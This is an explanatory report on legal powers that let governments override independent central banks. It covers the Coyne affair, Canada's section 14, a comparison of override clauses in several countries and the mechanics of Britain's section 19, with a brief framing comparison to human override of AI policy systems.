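# Government powers to override independent central banks, and what they teach about overriding AI policy systems

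## What it means for a government to override its central bank

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets the interest rate that most other rates in the economy follow. In most rich democracies, the law has the bank choose that rate instead of ministers, which economists call central bank independence. Some of these countries, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also give the government an override power, which is a legal power to replace, block or reverse a decision that the law otherwise leaves to an independent body. Governments almost never use it. Letting an AI system make public policy decisions while elected politicians keep the final say would be a similar arrangement, and central banks offer decades of experience with such override powers.

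### What a central bank decides

On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England raised its main interest rate, Bank Rate, by a quarter of a percentage point to 4 per cent. The decision was up to the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee, five from inside the Bank and four from outside. They voted eight to one for the rise, the first since 2023 (Popowicz, 2026, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*). At the previous meeting only three members had wanted a rise.

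Bank Rate is the interest rate commercial banks earn on money held at the Bank of England. When it rises, banks have less reason to lend cheaply to anyone else, so mortgages, overdrafts and business loans cost more, and savings accounts tend to pay more. The November rise adds £500 a year in interest to a £200,000 mortgage whose rate follows Bank Rate. Borrowers with fixed rates are affected when their deals end. On the day of the decision, Grice (2026), in *Mortgage holders brace for ‘painful rise’ after interest rate hike*, described households preparing for larger payments.

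The policy works by causing this pain. Households with less to spend buy less, firms that sell less find it harder to raise prices, and inflation slows. Some firms also stop hiring. A committee facing high inflation therefore has to choose how fast to bring it down, knowing that more jobs will be lost if it moves faster. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, a 1994 conference paper by Debelle and Fischer, gives the example of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, in 1991. The bank could have raised short-term interest rates to about 15 per cent and prevented some of the inflation it expected, but it moved more slowly and accepted higher inflation for longer. Such a decision helps some people and hurts others, so it seems odd at first that politicians would let anyone else make it.

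### Why politicians gave it away

A rate cut can make people feel better off before an election, while the inflation it causes may not show until afterwards. In a 2017 speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Debelle called the temptation to overheat the economy before an election one of the primary motivations for central bank independence.

Until 1997, Britain's finance minister, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, set interest rates after taking advice from the Bank of England. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, recount that the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, repeatedly rejected advice to raise rates in the months before the May 1997 election. He may have honestly doubted the Bank's forecasts, but voters and investors had no way to tell whether that was his reason or whether he was trying to win votes. Labour, then in opposition,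 kept its plan for an independent Bank out of the campaign, partly for fear that opponents would say a Labour vote meant higher rates. It announced the plan within days of winning.

The other reason, the time-inconsistency argument, would hold even without elections. A policy is time-inconsistent when it is the best to announce but is no longer the best to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it for inflation in 1983.

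Suppose workers and firms agree wages for the coming year, and the government then picks inflation of either 2 or 6 per cent. If inflation is higher than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Say the government gains 4 points for every percentage point of inflation above what was expected and loses 4 points for every percentage point below. It also loses 8 points for the harm done if inflation is 6 per cent instead of 2. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in the theory.

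| | Government delivers 2% | Government delivers 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bargain assumed 2% | 0 | 16 − 8 = +8 |
| Wage bargain assumed 6% | −16 | −8 |

The government does better by delivering 6 per cent inflation, whatever rate the wage bargain assumed. Workers know this, so they bargain for 6 per cent from the start. The country ends up with a score of −8, with high inflation and no extra jobs. A government that could bind itself to 2 per cent, and be believed, would score 0. It can therefore gain by giving the choice to someone who is not tempted to choose 6 per cent. Money and Banking's *A primer on central bank independence* (2015) says that low inflation needs a credible commitment that will sometimes be very unpopular.

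This argument gets less far than it seems to. Debelle and Fischer point out that economists first offered it as a case for a fixed monetary rule, which a technical office could apply without any independence at all. The case for an independent bank owes more to Kenneth Rogoff, who in 1985 proposed appointing a central banker with a stronger dislike of inflation than the public's. Such a person resists temptation but also does too little in a recession, so on Rogoff's own reasoning a central bank can be too independent. (Susanne Lohmann later added an override to his model.)

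The evidence that independent central banks lower inflation is decent but not conclusive. Among industrial countries, those with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, but the pattern disappeared in a sample that included developing countries. Debelle and Fischer also suspected that some nations dislike inflation more than others, and so have both low inflation and an independent bank. Independence did not make it cheap to reduce inflation either. They estimated that each percentage point taken off inflation in the early 1980s cost the United States 1.8 per cent of GDP and Germany 3.6 per cent, although the Bundesbank had the stronger reputation. In 2017 Debelle cited newer work in which the link with low inflation held up over another twenty years of data, but he conceded that for advanced economies the case rested mostly on assertion, because nobody can observe what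 would have happened without independence.

### Who sets the goal

Debelle and Fischer distinguished two meanings of "independent". A central bank has goal independence when it can set the final aims of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose the means, such as the level of interest rates, even if others set the aims. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government set an inflation goal. Britain adopted much the same division in 1998. Parliament made price stability the Bank of England's primary objective, the Treasury defines it (as 2 per cent inflation, in recent years), and the Bank sets the interest rate. The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank choose their own numerical targets.

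Debelle and Fischer preferred the New Zealand arrangement and had some data to support it. Across 17 industrial countries, lower inflation was associated with a legal duty to pursue monetary stability and with control over instruments, while the rules for appointing officials made no clear difference. The estimates were imprecise because the sample was so small. Mishkin (2018) favored the same arrangement on principle, arguing that in a democracy the central bank should be goal dependent if possible.

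The main objection to independence also rests on democratic principle. When Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, proposed an independent Bank in 1988, Margaret Thatcher thought people would see it as "an abdication by the Chancellor". Voters cannot remove the committee that sets interest rates, even though rates move income between savers and borrowers and can put people out of work. Debelle replies that unelected officials in many fields carry out policy towards goals politicians have chosen, and that a central bank is no different so long as it must account for its results.

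That works less well when the goal leaves a lot open. A target of 2 per cent does not settle how many jobs to give up to reach it a year sooner, and in 1994 Debelle and Fischer themselves did not want to leave this trade-off to a bank under no political pressure. In Britain, when inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Governor must explain why in an open letter, and the Chancellor can at least reply that the Bank's plan is too fast or too slow. The reply is not binding, but the Treasury also has a reserve power to override the Bank in exceptional cases, with Parliament's approval.

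Elected politicians can also keep the power to remove officials instead of the power to overrule their decisions. *Central Bank Independence*, a 1994 Reserve Bank of Australia speech, quotes an early plan for a board of commissioners to control the issue of money. Ministers would have had no influence over the commissioners, but Parliament could have voted to remove them.

### An override and its substitutes

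A government overrides its central bank when it uses a legal power to change a particular decision, such as the level of the interest rate, without changing the members, goal or statute of the bank's rate-setting committee. Formal procedures for doing this are uncommon. Meade, in *Political framework and legal status*, part of a 2009 report for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found them in the laws of 19 per cent of 47 central banks.

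The United States has no such procedure, and events there in 2026 show how much harder it is to rely on persuasion or appointments instead. Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded rate cuts to make borrowing cheaper for homeowners, businesses and the government itself (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but he did not get as many as he wanted. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice, then replaced Jerome Powell as chair of the Federal Reserve. On 1 July Warsh promised to stay independent and bring inflation down, which probably ruled out the cuts, according to *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (ABC News, 2026). The Federal Reserve raised rates in September, and Trump attacked its "hostile" board but defended Warsh, as reported in *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh* (Carter, 2026).

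In August 2025 Trump also moved to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud. Fortune (2026) noted that critics saw this as an attempt to control interest rates. In June 2026 the Supreme Court let Cook stay in office while the case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that, under the 5–4 ruling, a president may remove a governor only for cause, after notice and a hearing. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook are sufficient cause. Even a successful dismissal would not have changed the interest rate until the remaining members of the rate-setting committee voted to change it.

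A government can also amend the law. How hard that is depends on the legal basis of the bank's authority. A government can change a decree almost at will, while the European Central Bank's statute rests on a treaty that can be changed only if every member state agrees. BIS's *Relations with government*, from the same 2009 report, warns that changing the statute during a quarrel may damage the bank's autonomy for a long time, and counts it as an advantage of override powers that they can make such a change unnecessary.

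Private persuasion is the easiest method for a government to use and the hardest for outsiders to see. In most of the countries the BIS surveyed, the governor and finance minister spoke by telephone once or twice a month, and Norway's governor met the finance minister the day before each rate meeting. Such talks have innocent uses, and a central bank can always refuse a government's request. In 1988 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, publicly rebuked a Treasury official who had written to ask for looser monetary policy.

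Changing the target is the closest substitute for an override. Suppose inflation in Britain is 3.5 per cent, the Monetary Policy Committee is about to raise rates, and a week before the vote the Chancellor publishes a new target of 4 per cent. According to Salib and Ghazaleh, the Treasury sets the target by publishing a letter, with no formal duty to consult the Bank and no vote in Parliament. The target must still count as price stability, which would rule out a high single-digit figure but not 4 per cent. Under the new target, the committee might have good reason to cut rates instead of raising them.

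In law this is still not an override. The members vote as before, they could raise rates anyway if they expected inflation of 5 per cent, and the Chancellor cannot name a rate. The new target also governs every later decision, so wage bargains everywhere will start to assume 4 per cent, which is a serious drawback if the Chancellor only wants to win one vote. There is still reason to worry. Some Bank officials feared "subtle backseat driving" in 2013, when the Treasury used a letter to nudge the committee towards giving public guidance on future rates. If the Chancellor restored the old target once the vote had passed, the change would be an override in practice, though not in law.

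A former Norwegian law is another borderline case. It required the central bank to submit any decision of special importance to the finance ministry before making it. Submission alone was not an override, because the bank could hear the ministry's views and still go ahead. But it gave the government time to issue a formal instruction, which would have been an override. The two steps need separate names so that readers don't mistake every consultation for interference.

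A minister might mention the override power in a phone call, and the bank might then raise interest rates by less than it had planned. Nobody has used the power, and the decision is still legally the bank's own. This is persuasion, though unusually forceful, and a count of how often governments have overridden their central banks would not include it.

### How strong the formal powers are

Formal powers differ in what happens when the bank refuses to give way. The examples come from the BIS report and describe the law as of 2009.

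| Power | What the government may do | If the bank stands firm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for delay | Ask the board to postpone a vote until its next meeting | The bank's own decision stands, at most somewhat later | Japan |
| Request to reconsider | Send a decision back for another vote | The bank can confirm it | Korea, at first |
| Veto | Strike the decision down | The previous policy continues | Korea, if the President rejects the confirmed decision |
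| Direction | Order a particular policy | The bank must carry it out | Canada, Malaysia, New Zealand |

Korea appears twice because its law combined two powers. The finance minister could publicly ask the bank's policy board to reconsider a decision, and if at least five members confirmed it, the country's President had the final say. A request to reconsider is much stronger when the President can overrule the board's answer, so the label on a clause can mislead if it doesn't show who decides last.

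A government can use a direction, a binding instruction to the central bank, to impose a policy the bank never chose. A veto can only strike down a decision the bank has made, and it needs a fallback, the rule or decision that then applies instead. For interest rates, the fallback is the existing rate. If a government vetoes a rise from 3.75 to 4 per cent, the rate stays at 3.75. But if the government wants a cut and the bank has decided to do nothing, a veto won't produce one. A direction also requires the government to specify the policy it wants precisely enough for the bank to carry it out.

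## The choices in drafting an override clause

Section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act lets the finance minister give the Bank a direction on monetary policy. Parliament added it in 1967, six years after the government and the Bank's Governor had a dispute that neither had a legal way to settle. Anyone drafting such a clause has to make at least eight choices, and the Canadian dispute is a useful test of them.

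### The Coyne affair

James Coyne became Governor in January 1955 and focused on holding down inflation and making Canada less reliant on foreign savings. *A History of the Canadian Dollar* reports that unemployment rose from 3.4 per cent in 1956 to 7.2 per cent in 1961. John Diefenbaker's Conservative government wanted easier credit, and late in 1960 twenty-nine economists signed a letter calling for Coyne's dismissal. It is still unclear whether his policy was too tight. In *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, Siklos (2008) tested it against figures published at the time, found it exceedingly tight on two occasions, and reached the Scottish verdict of "not proven".

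Ministers could not direct the Bank or dismiss Coyne, who held office "during good behaviour" and whom only an act of Parliament could remove. The law did let the cabinet disallow the Governor's veto of a decision by the Bank's own board, but this override did not cover disputes between the Bank and the government. For years ministers had found their lack of power convenient. As late as 1961 the finance minister, Donald Fleming, maintained that the government had no power over the Bank and was not responsible for its actions. Siklos notes that Fleming had argued the opposite five years earlier, when he was in opposition.

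Macfarlane (2008), in *The Value of a “Coyne”*, recounts that in February 1961 the cabinet planned to wait for Coyne's term to run out in December. In March, Fleming learned that the Bank's board had almost doubled Coyne's pension, to $25,000 a year, without publishing the by-law. On 30 May he asked Coyne to resign. Coyne refused, and refused again after the board voted 9 to 1 for his resignation. He also gave the press copies of his letters to Fleming.

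The government was left with legislating the Governor out of office. Bill C-114, introduced on 20 June, had a single clause, which declared his position vacant. The Conservatives denied Coyne a hearing in the House of Commons and passed the bill there on 7 July. In the Senate, where the opposition Liberals had a majority, a committee heard only Coyne. Coyne (1961), in *Statement by J. E. Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada*, told the senators that the bill raised the questions of when a Governor ought to resign early and what counts as a lack of good behaviour. On 12 July the committee found no misconduct. The full Senate agreed the next day, and Coyne resigned, as he had already told the committee he would.

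Neither of the two questions was about monetary policy. Passing the bill would not in itself have eased credit, because that decision would have moved to another Governor. Coyne made good use of this in the Senate, arguing that there could be no conflict over monetary policy since the government had no such policy and refused responsibility for any.

The affair did the government considerable harm. A reported 60 per cent of people who had heard of it sided with Coyne, and 9 per cent with the Conservatives. The party fell from 208 seats to 116 at the 1962 election. Macfarlane thinks the affair contributed to that result but admits it is hard to tell how much.

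An override clause would have given Fleming a way to change the policy without attacking Coyne's character. It might not have prevented the conflict, because Coyne and the cabinet disliked each other and were also arguing about a pension, which a direction on interest rates would not have settled.

### Rasminsky's terms and section 14

Louis Rasminsky, who succeeded Coyne on 24 July, had put his views to the government and the Bank's directors while they were considering him for the post. He published them a week after taking office. Rasminsky (1961) wanted the law to establish that the Bank would ordinarily be responsible for monetary policy, and that the government, if it disapproved of that policy, would have "the right and the responsibility to direct the Bank".

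He meant the second principle for a serious and persistent conflict that both sides had failed to resolve despite long and conscientious efforts. The government would then take direct responsibility for the policy, and a Governor who could not in good conscience carry it out would have a duty to resign. Coyne had held much the same view about resigning, but he had no formal instruction to show him and everyone else that it was time to do so.

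Parliament enacted most of this in 1967. Under section 14 of the Government of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), a directive (the Canadian term for a direction) goes through these steps:

1. The finance minister and the Governor consult regularly on monetary policy.
2. If the minister and the Bank still differ over the policy to follow, the minister consults the Governor about a directive and obtains the cabinet's approval.
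3. The minister gives the Governor a written directive, in specific terms and for a specified period.
4. The Bank must comply.
5. The government publishes the directive at once in the *Canada Gazette*, its official journal, and puts it before Parliament within 15 days, or within the first 15 sitting days if Parliament is away.

Formally, the approval comes from the Governor in Council, meaning the governor general acting on the cabinet's advice. BIS's 2009 summary mistakenly gives this role to the Prime Minister. The distinction matters in a draft because a prime minister and a cabinet can disagree.

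Two of Rasminsky's safeguards are missing from the Act. His "serious and persistent conflict" became "a difference of opinion", a much lower bar. The Act also omits the duty to resign, and there is a good case for leaving it out. No court can examine a Governor's conscience, and a minister who wanted a new Governor could force out the current one by writing a directive that the Governor was bound to refuse.

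### The trigger

A drafter can let the government use the override in any persistent disagreement with the central bank, or only in an emergency. Canada's clause requires just a disagreement that consultation has failed to resolve. This suits the dispute Canada had, when 7 per cent unemployment was painful but hardly a national emergency, and it spares the minister from having to declare one. The drawback is that a minister can meet the condition merely by continuing to disagree, so any rate rise before an election could lead to a directive.

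Britain's section 19 applies only in extreme economic circumstances. This limit should prevent routine use, and it gives Parliament a standard for judging the minister's reasons. The limit also means that a government in a long but ordinary quarrel with its central bank is no better off than Fleming was. It can persuade the bank, wait for the Governor's term to end, or change the law.

A third option is to have no trigger. Under the Malaysian law that BIS described in 2009, the finance minister could issue a directive at any time. The Star's *New central bank act comes into force* (2009) reported that a new Act replaced that law in November 2009. Malaysia's Ministry of Finance attributed the new Act to the central bank's growing role and two financial crises, so the repeal isn't evidence that the directive power had caused trouble.

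The drafter also has to decide who judges whether the condition holds. In Korea the finance minister can challenge a decision that he or she believes conflicts with the government's economic policy. A minister can easily claim to believe this, and the claim is hard to disprove. If the condition is meant to restrain a determined minister, it should refer to facts that other people can check, such as the bank's rejection of the same request at two successive meetings.

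### Who decides

Malaysia's finance minister could act alone, which is quick and makes it clear to voters whom to blame. But a finance minister also borrows on the government's behalf, so has a reason to want low interest rates whatever the state of the economy. Canada requires the cabinet's approval, which brings in colleagues with other interests. This check is easy to overrate, though, since Diefenbaker's cabinet was unanimous that Coyne had to go.

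In Korea, a minister can ask the central bank's board to reconsider a decision, and if the board confirms it in a second vote, the President settles the matter. This procedure, Article 92 of the Bank of Korea Act ("Request for Reconsideration"), was still in the law after the 2018 amendments (English edition, KLRI 2018). Reconsideration gives both sides time to think, and the board can strengthen its case by voting for the decision twice. The President is not a neutral judge, though, because the minister belongs to the President's own government.

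Japan leaves the final decision to the central bank. Ministers may make proposals to its policy board or ask for a delay, and the board votes on whether to agree. On 11 August 2000, most of the board wanted to raise the Bank of Japan's overnight interest rate, which it had held at about zero since February 1999. The government's representatives thought the recovery was too weak and asked the board to wait. The board refused and raised the rate to 0.25 per cent the same day.

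The economy weakened within months, and by March 2001 the bank had brought the rate back to about zero. The government may well have been right, but it had no power to overrule the board. Its request did force the board to refuse openly, and it put the government's objection on record before anyone knew how the decision would turn out. A drafter who only wants ministers to get a proper hearing could copy the Japanese clause, but it would not give elected politicians the final say.

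### Scope

A direction can set the policy itself or change the goal that the policy serves. In Canada a direction must be specific, so the minister cannot just order the Bank to "support growth". If the policy fails, the written direction shows that it was the minister's. But the minister then has to get the policy right. An interest rate that makes sense in March can be wrong by June, and the central bank's economists, who would normally notice, are now carrying out the minister's decision.

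Under New Zealand's 1989 Act, since replaced, the government could direct the central bank to pursue a different economic objective, but the bank still chose the interest rate. This design leaves the technical work to the people trained to do it and limits ministers to a question that voters can follow. It is a poor way to stop a particular rate rise, because the bank may conclude that the new objective also requires one.

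The drafter must also decide which of the bank's activities the clause covers. India's section 7 covers all of the central bank's business, including its supervision of commercial banks. A broad clause is more likely to cover disputes the drafters didn't foresee, but it also lets a minister intervene on behalf of a single troubled bank. Canada limits directives to monetary policy, but that boundary can be unclear. Section 18 lets the Bank of Canada buy securities either to conduct monetary policy or to protect the stability of the financial system. If it bought government bonds in a crisis and gave both reasons, lawyers could dispute whether the minister was entitled to stop it. A definition of monetary policy that lists the instruments by name would avoid this problem, but it would need updating whenever the Bank adopted a new one.

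### Consulting the governor

Before 1967, Canadian law did not require the minister and the Governor to talk. Coyne and Fleming wrote to each other often but, according to Siklos, never saw the need to meet and work out how monetary policy and the government's budgets should fit together. Section 14 now requires the minister and the Governor to consult regularly, and again before the minister issues a directive. The argument for the second consultation is that it gives each side a last chance to give way before the disagreement becomes public.

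The same meeting also gives the minister a good opportunity to apply pressure in private. A minister who brings a draft directive may get the interest rate he wants without issuing it, and the public will never know. Nor does a duty to consult give the Governor any right to be heard publicly. Under section 14, the government must publish the directive, but it need not publish the Governor's objections.

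Malaysia's former law addressed that by requiring the minister to present both the directive and the central bank's objection to the legislature if the bank objected. Coyne had to give letters to journalists to make his case public, and the Conservatives then accused him of breaking his oath of secrecy. A written objection would have been more dignified, and more useful to the legislators who had to judge between the two men. The requirement slows the process a little and gives the opposition a ready-made argument against the government. The two devices work well together, and a drafter can reasonably include both.

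### Publicity

Much of BIS's case for override powers depends on publicity. A government that openly takes over monetary policy has to name the policy it prefers, and the Governor can resign over it. A respected Governor's resignation could be a major blow, so a government that fears it will keep to policies that still have some support in financial markets. A secret direction would remove most of this pressure.

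Secrecy is easier to defend when the direction concerns a loan to a failing bank, because the news could start the panic that the loan was meant to prevent. There is almost no case for secrecy about interest rates, because a rate has little effect unless the central bank announces it. India's section 7 does not require publication of any direction. A clause with a wide scope could instead require immediate publication for monetary policy and allow a delay for emergency lending.

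It also matters when the dispute becomes public. In Canada the public learns of it once the minister has issued a directive. In Korea the minister's request for reconsideration must be public, so people know about the dispute before the board decides whether to uphold its original decision. Early publication makes it harder for the bank to give way quietly, but it may also turn a disagreement that a second meeting could have settled into a public confrontation.

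### Parliament's approval

Canada's Parliament receives the directive but does not have to approve it. Members can debate it, and as a last resort they can bring down the government, but the directive is already in force. If the minister issues it in July, during the summer recess, members may not formally receive it until the autumn. The advantage is that the directive takes effect quickly, and banks and investors know that the policy will not lapse because of a lost vote a few weeks later.

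Britain requires both Houses of Parliament to approve a direction. Their approval gives it more democratic authority than a minister's signature can, and the process exposes the government's reasons to questioning. The difficulty of getting approval depends mostly on who controls the second chamber, because a government with a majority will usually win in the lower house. In Canada, the Conservatives easily got Bill C-114, which would have removed Coyne, through the lower house, but the Liberal majority in the Senate stopped it. Those senators would probably have rejected a direction to Coyne too. Whether such a veto is a safeguard or an obstruction depends on whether one thinks an appointed chamber should be able to overrule an elected one on interest rates.

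The legislature can approve a direction before or after it takes effect. Prior approval gives investors days or weeks to bet on the result. With later approval, as in Britain, the government can act at once, but the clause has to specify what happens to the interest rate if Parliament votes no.

### Duration

Under New Zealand's 1989 Act, a directive lasted at most 12 months, but the government could renew it. Canada requires a directive to specify a period but sets no maximum, so a minister could choose ten years. The argument for a short limit is that it prevents an emergency measure from becoming the normal way to run monetary policy. Each renewal also makes the government defend its decision again, with new evidence of how the policy is working.

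A direction that is too short may achieve very little, because the interest rate on a two-year loan roughly follows the average central bank rate that investors expect over those two years. If the government orders the central bank to cut its rate from 4 to 3 per cent, and investors expect the rate to return to 4 per cent as soon as the direction ends, a short direction lowers that average only slightly.

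| Length of the direction | Fall in the two-year rate | Saving on a £200,000 two-year fixed-rate loan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 × 3/24 = 0.125 points | £250 a year |
| 12 months | 1 × 12/24 = 0.5 points | £1,000 a year |
| 24 months | 1 × 24/24 = 1 point | £2,000 a year |

The figures are illustrative and leave out fear of inflation, which could make lenders charge higher rates. But they show that a three-month direction gives borrowers on two-year loans only an eighth of the cut that the government announced. That may be enough for a government that wants to stop a single mistaken rate rise or get through a few weeks of panic. A government that wants to change the course of the economy will need a longer direction and will have to accept more of the blame for what follows.

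Canada's clause also leaves open what happens when a directive expires. The 3 per cent rate might continue until the bank next votes, or it might return to 4 per cent automatically. Keeping the 3 per cent rate is less abrupt, but it leaves the government's choice in place after the directive's legal authority has ended. A drafter can settle this in one sentence, for example by requiring the bank to vote on the day the directive expires.

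### The bank's objectives in the meantime

A central bank with a legal duty to aim for 2 per cent inflation may breach that duty if it obeys a government order to cut interest rates while inflation is at 5 per cent. Britain avoids this by suspending the bank's statutory objectives while the order is in force, so nobody can accuse the Governor of breaking the law by obeying it. But firms and workers then have to agree wages without knowing what inflation rate the authorities are aiming for.

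Under New Zealand's 1989 Act, an override directive replaced the central bank's goal. The Governor and the finance minister then had 30 days to negotiate a new agreement on policy targets consistent with the directive. People could plan around the published target, even if they disliked it. The negotiation is the weak point, because a Governor who opposed the directive had little reason to hurry. A similar clause should provide for a failure to agree, perhaps by letting the minister set the target alone after the deadline.

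Canada could leave the matter out because its Act contains no inflation target. The Bank's purposes appear only in the preamble, which mentions production, trade, prices and employment, so the government could claim that almost any directive serves one of them. A country that writes a numerical target or a single primary objective into its statute can't leave the matter out.

### The clauses compared

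The Korean, Malaysian, New Zealand and Japanese rows describe the law as of 2009. The Australian row describes section 11 of the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* as it stood before Parliament amended the Act in 2024. A dash means BIS's summary gives no rule on the point.

| Country | Trigger | Who decides | Scope | The bank's say | Publicity and parliament | Duration | Objectives meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
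| Britain | Extreme economic circumstances, and the public interest | Treasury | Monetary policy | Treasury consults the Governor | Both Houses must approve within 28 days | At most 3 months | Suspended |
| Canada | Disagreement that survives consultation | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Monetary policy, in specific terms | Minister consults the Governor | Immediate publication; Parliament receives it but need not vote | As the directive specifies, with no maximum | No provision |
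| Australia | Treasurer and board fail to agree | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Monetary and banking policy | Board gives a written statement | Both Houses receive the order and the board's statement | No maximum | No provision |
| India | Government considers it necessary in the public interest | Central government | All of the bank's business | Government consults the Governor | No requirement | No maximum | No provision |
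| New Zealand (1989 Act, since replaced) | – | Government, on the finance minister's advice | The economic objective | Governor negotiates new targets | Publication and presentation to Parliament | At most 12 months, renewable | New targets within 30 days |
| Malaysia (1958 Act, since repealed) | None | Finance minister | – | Bank may object | Legislature receives the directive and any objection | – | – |
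| Korea | Minister believes a decision conflicts with government economic policy | President, if the board confirms its decision | A decision of the board | Board can confirm with at least five votes | Minister's request is public | – | – |
| Japan | None | The bank's own board | Timing of a vote | Board can refuse | – | Until the next meeting | – |

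## How a direction under section 19 of the Bank of England Act would work

Britain's override power is in a single section of the Bank of England Act 1998, headed *Treasury's reserve powers*. Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, expected governments to use it "rarely, if at all". None has used it yet, so any account of how it would work has to rely on its wording, what ministers told Parliament in 1997 and 1998, and the work of the few lawyers who have studied it since.

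### What the section requires

After consulting the Governor, the Treasury may give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" both require them. A 1946 Act lets the Treasury direct the Bank on most other matters, but section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* removed monetary policy from that power.

The Treasury must consult the Governor, but it can ignore the advice, and the consultation need not be in writing. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) says a telephone call might satisfy the same requirement in the 1946 Act. The Treasury need not consult the other eight members of the Monetary Policy Committee, even if they outvoted the Governor on the decision it wants to change.

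The direction must take the form of an order, a law that ministers make under powers in an Act. Lord Taverne, a former Treasury minister, thought this too rigid for managing interest rates. According to Hansard (1998), the official record, he told the House of Lords on 4 March 1998 that he would prefer a public statement that Parliament could debate. Lord McIntosh of Haringey, speaking for the government, answered that the order would be very simple and that Parliament rightly expected to approve such an important step.

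Salib and Ghazaleh think the committee might have no role left if the order names an interest rate. If the order instead gives the Bank a different objective, the committee could still choose the rate that best serves that objective. The order can also adjust the statutory rules on the committee to suit the direction, for example by lifting procedures that would slow the committee down in a crisis.

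Section 11 of the Act, which sets the Bank's monetary objectives, has no effect while the order is in force, whatever the order contains. Even if the Treasury only wanted the Bank to postpone some sales of government bonds by a month, the Bank's legal duty to maintain price stability would be suspended for that month. The Treasury could write an inflation goal into the direction to reassure investors, but it is not required to.

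### An order on the calendar

Suppose a war in the autumn of 2027 cuts off much of the world's oil. Inflation is heading for 7 per cent, firms are closing, and the committee is about to raise Bank Rate from 4 to 6 per cent. The Chancellor thinks this would turn a recession into a slump and talks to the Governor over the weekend, but they don't reach an agreement. On Monday 1 November the Treasury makes an order directing the Bank to keep Bank Rate at 4 per cent.

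The order can take effect the day it is made, before any vote. The Treasury must also formally present the text to both Houses of Parliament. McIntosh promised that a statement of the government's reasons would accompany any such order, although the Act does not require one.

The Treasury Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, would then probably hold a hearing. Around the time of the Act, it indicated that it would urgently take evidence from both the Chancellor and the Governor and pass it to Parliament, though that plan does not bind today's committee. A hearing would be valuable because section 19 gives the Governor no right to object in public.

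Both Houses have to approve the order within 28 days, counting the day the Treasury makes it and every weekend. The period ends at midnight on Sunday 28 November, so in practice the last day for a vote is probably Friday the 26th. (Salib and Skinner say in a footnote that only sitting days count. If both Houses sat from Monday to Thursday, that would move the deadline to 16 December, but it is a misreading of the section.)

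If the House of Lords voted against the order on 10 November, the rate would still stay at 4 per cent until 28 November unless the Treasury withdrew the order. An order without approval lapses at the end of the 28 days, and section 19 has no provision for ending it earlier. Ministers could use the remaining time to try for a second vote.

If both Houses approve, the order lasts until the end of 31 January 2028, because the three months run from 1 November rather than from the vote. The committee then regains its powers and the Bank's objectives apply again. Section 19 does not set the interest rate for 1 February, so presumably it stays at 4 per cent until the members vote to change it. With inflation at 7 per cent, they might do so very quickly.

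The 28-day count leaves out any time when Parliament is dissolved for an election or prorogued between sessions, and any time when either House adjourns for more than four days. The three months keep running during these periods. Parliament usually takes a long summer break and another in early autumn for the party conferences, so the 28 days take longer to run out for an order made in summer. The table compares the November order with one from July, using invented sitting dates.

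| | November order | July order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury makes the order | Monday 1 November 2027 | Monday 19 July 2027 |
| Breaks of more than four days | None before the deadline | 23 July to 5 September, and 17 September to 10 October |
| Days that count towards the 28 | 1 to 28 November | 19 to 22 July (4 days), 6 to 16 September (11), 11 to 23 October (13) |
| Deadline for approval | End of 28 November | End of 23 October |
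| Three-month limit | End of 31 January 2028 | End of 18 October |
| Longest the order can last without a vote | 28 days | 92 days |

The July order runs for its full three months, and neither House has to vote on it. The Earl of Home, a Conservative peer, saw part of this problem in 1998. He feared a government could issue one order after another from the end of July until Parliament came back, and he proposed cutting the 28 days to 14 so ministers would have to recall Parliament. McIntosh replied that 28 days was normal for emergency orders, and quoted the rule about adjournments as a reassurance. The rule makes the problem worse, because it lets a single order do what Home thought would take several. A government that tried this would be under heavy pressure to recall Parliament, but section 19 doesn't oblige it to.

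Home was also right that the Treasury can follow one order with another. The three-month limit applies to each order, not to the override as a whole. A second order on 19 October would have to meet the same conditions, but it would start a new 28-day period, which would run to 15 November if Parliament sat throughout. By then the government would have controlled monetary policy for almost four months without winning a vote. A drafter copying section 19 could prevent this by letting the 28 days run during adjournments, or by requiring the government to recall Parliament within a week.

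### What counts as extreme

The Act does not define "extreme economic circumstances". On 2 December 1997, in a House of Commons committee, MPs asked the responsible Treasury minister which of the main economic events of the previous 25 years would have met the test.

Salib and Skinner report that the minister did not think Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism would have qualified. The mechanism kept the pound within set limits against other European currencies until heavy selling forced the pound out in September 1992. She said an event like the Gulf War of 1991 might have qualified because of its "extreme economic consequences" for oil supplies.

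The difference between the two is not obvious. The minister may have been thinking of their causes, since the war came from outside, whereas the exchange-rate policy that collapsed in 1992 was the government's own, but this is only a guess. Taverne thought the reserve power important partly because the committee had no responsibility for the exchange rate, so he evidently had currency crises in mind.

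The government was no clearer about whether the crisis of 1976, when Britain had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, would have counted as "extreme economic circumstances". When MPs asked, the Economic Secretary to the Treasury said "That is an interesting point". Home told the Lords that, short of war, he could hardly think of anything worse than that crisis. But Lord Peston, who had advised ministers at the time, remembered no panic and a situation completely under control.

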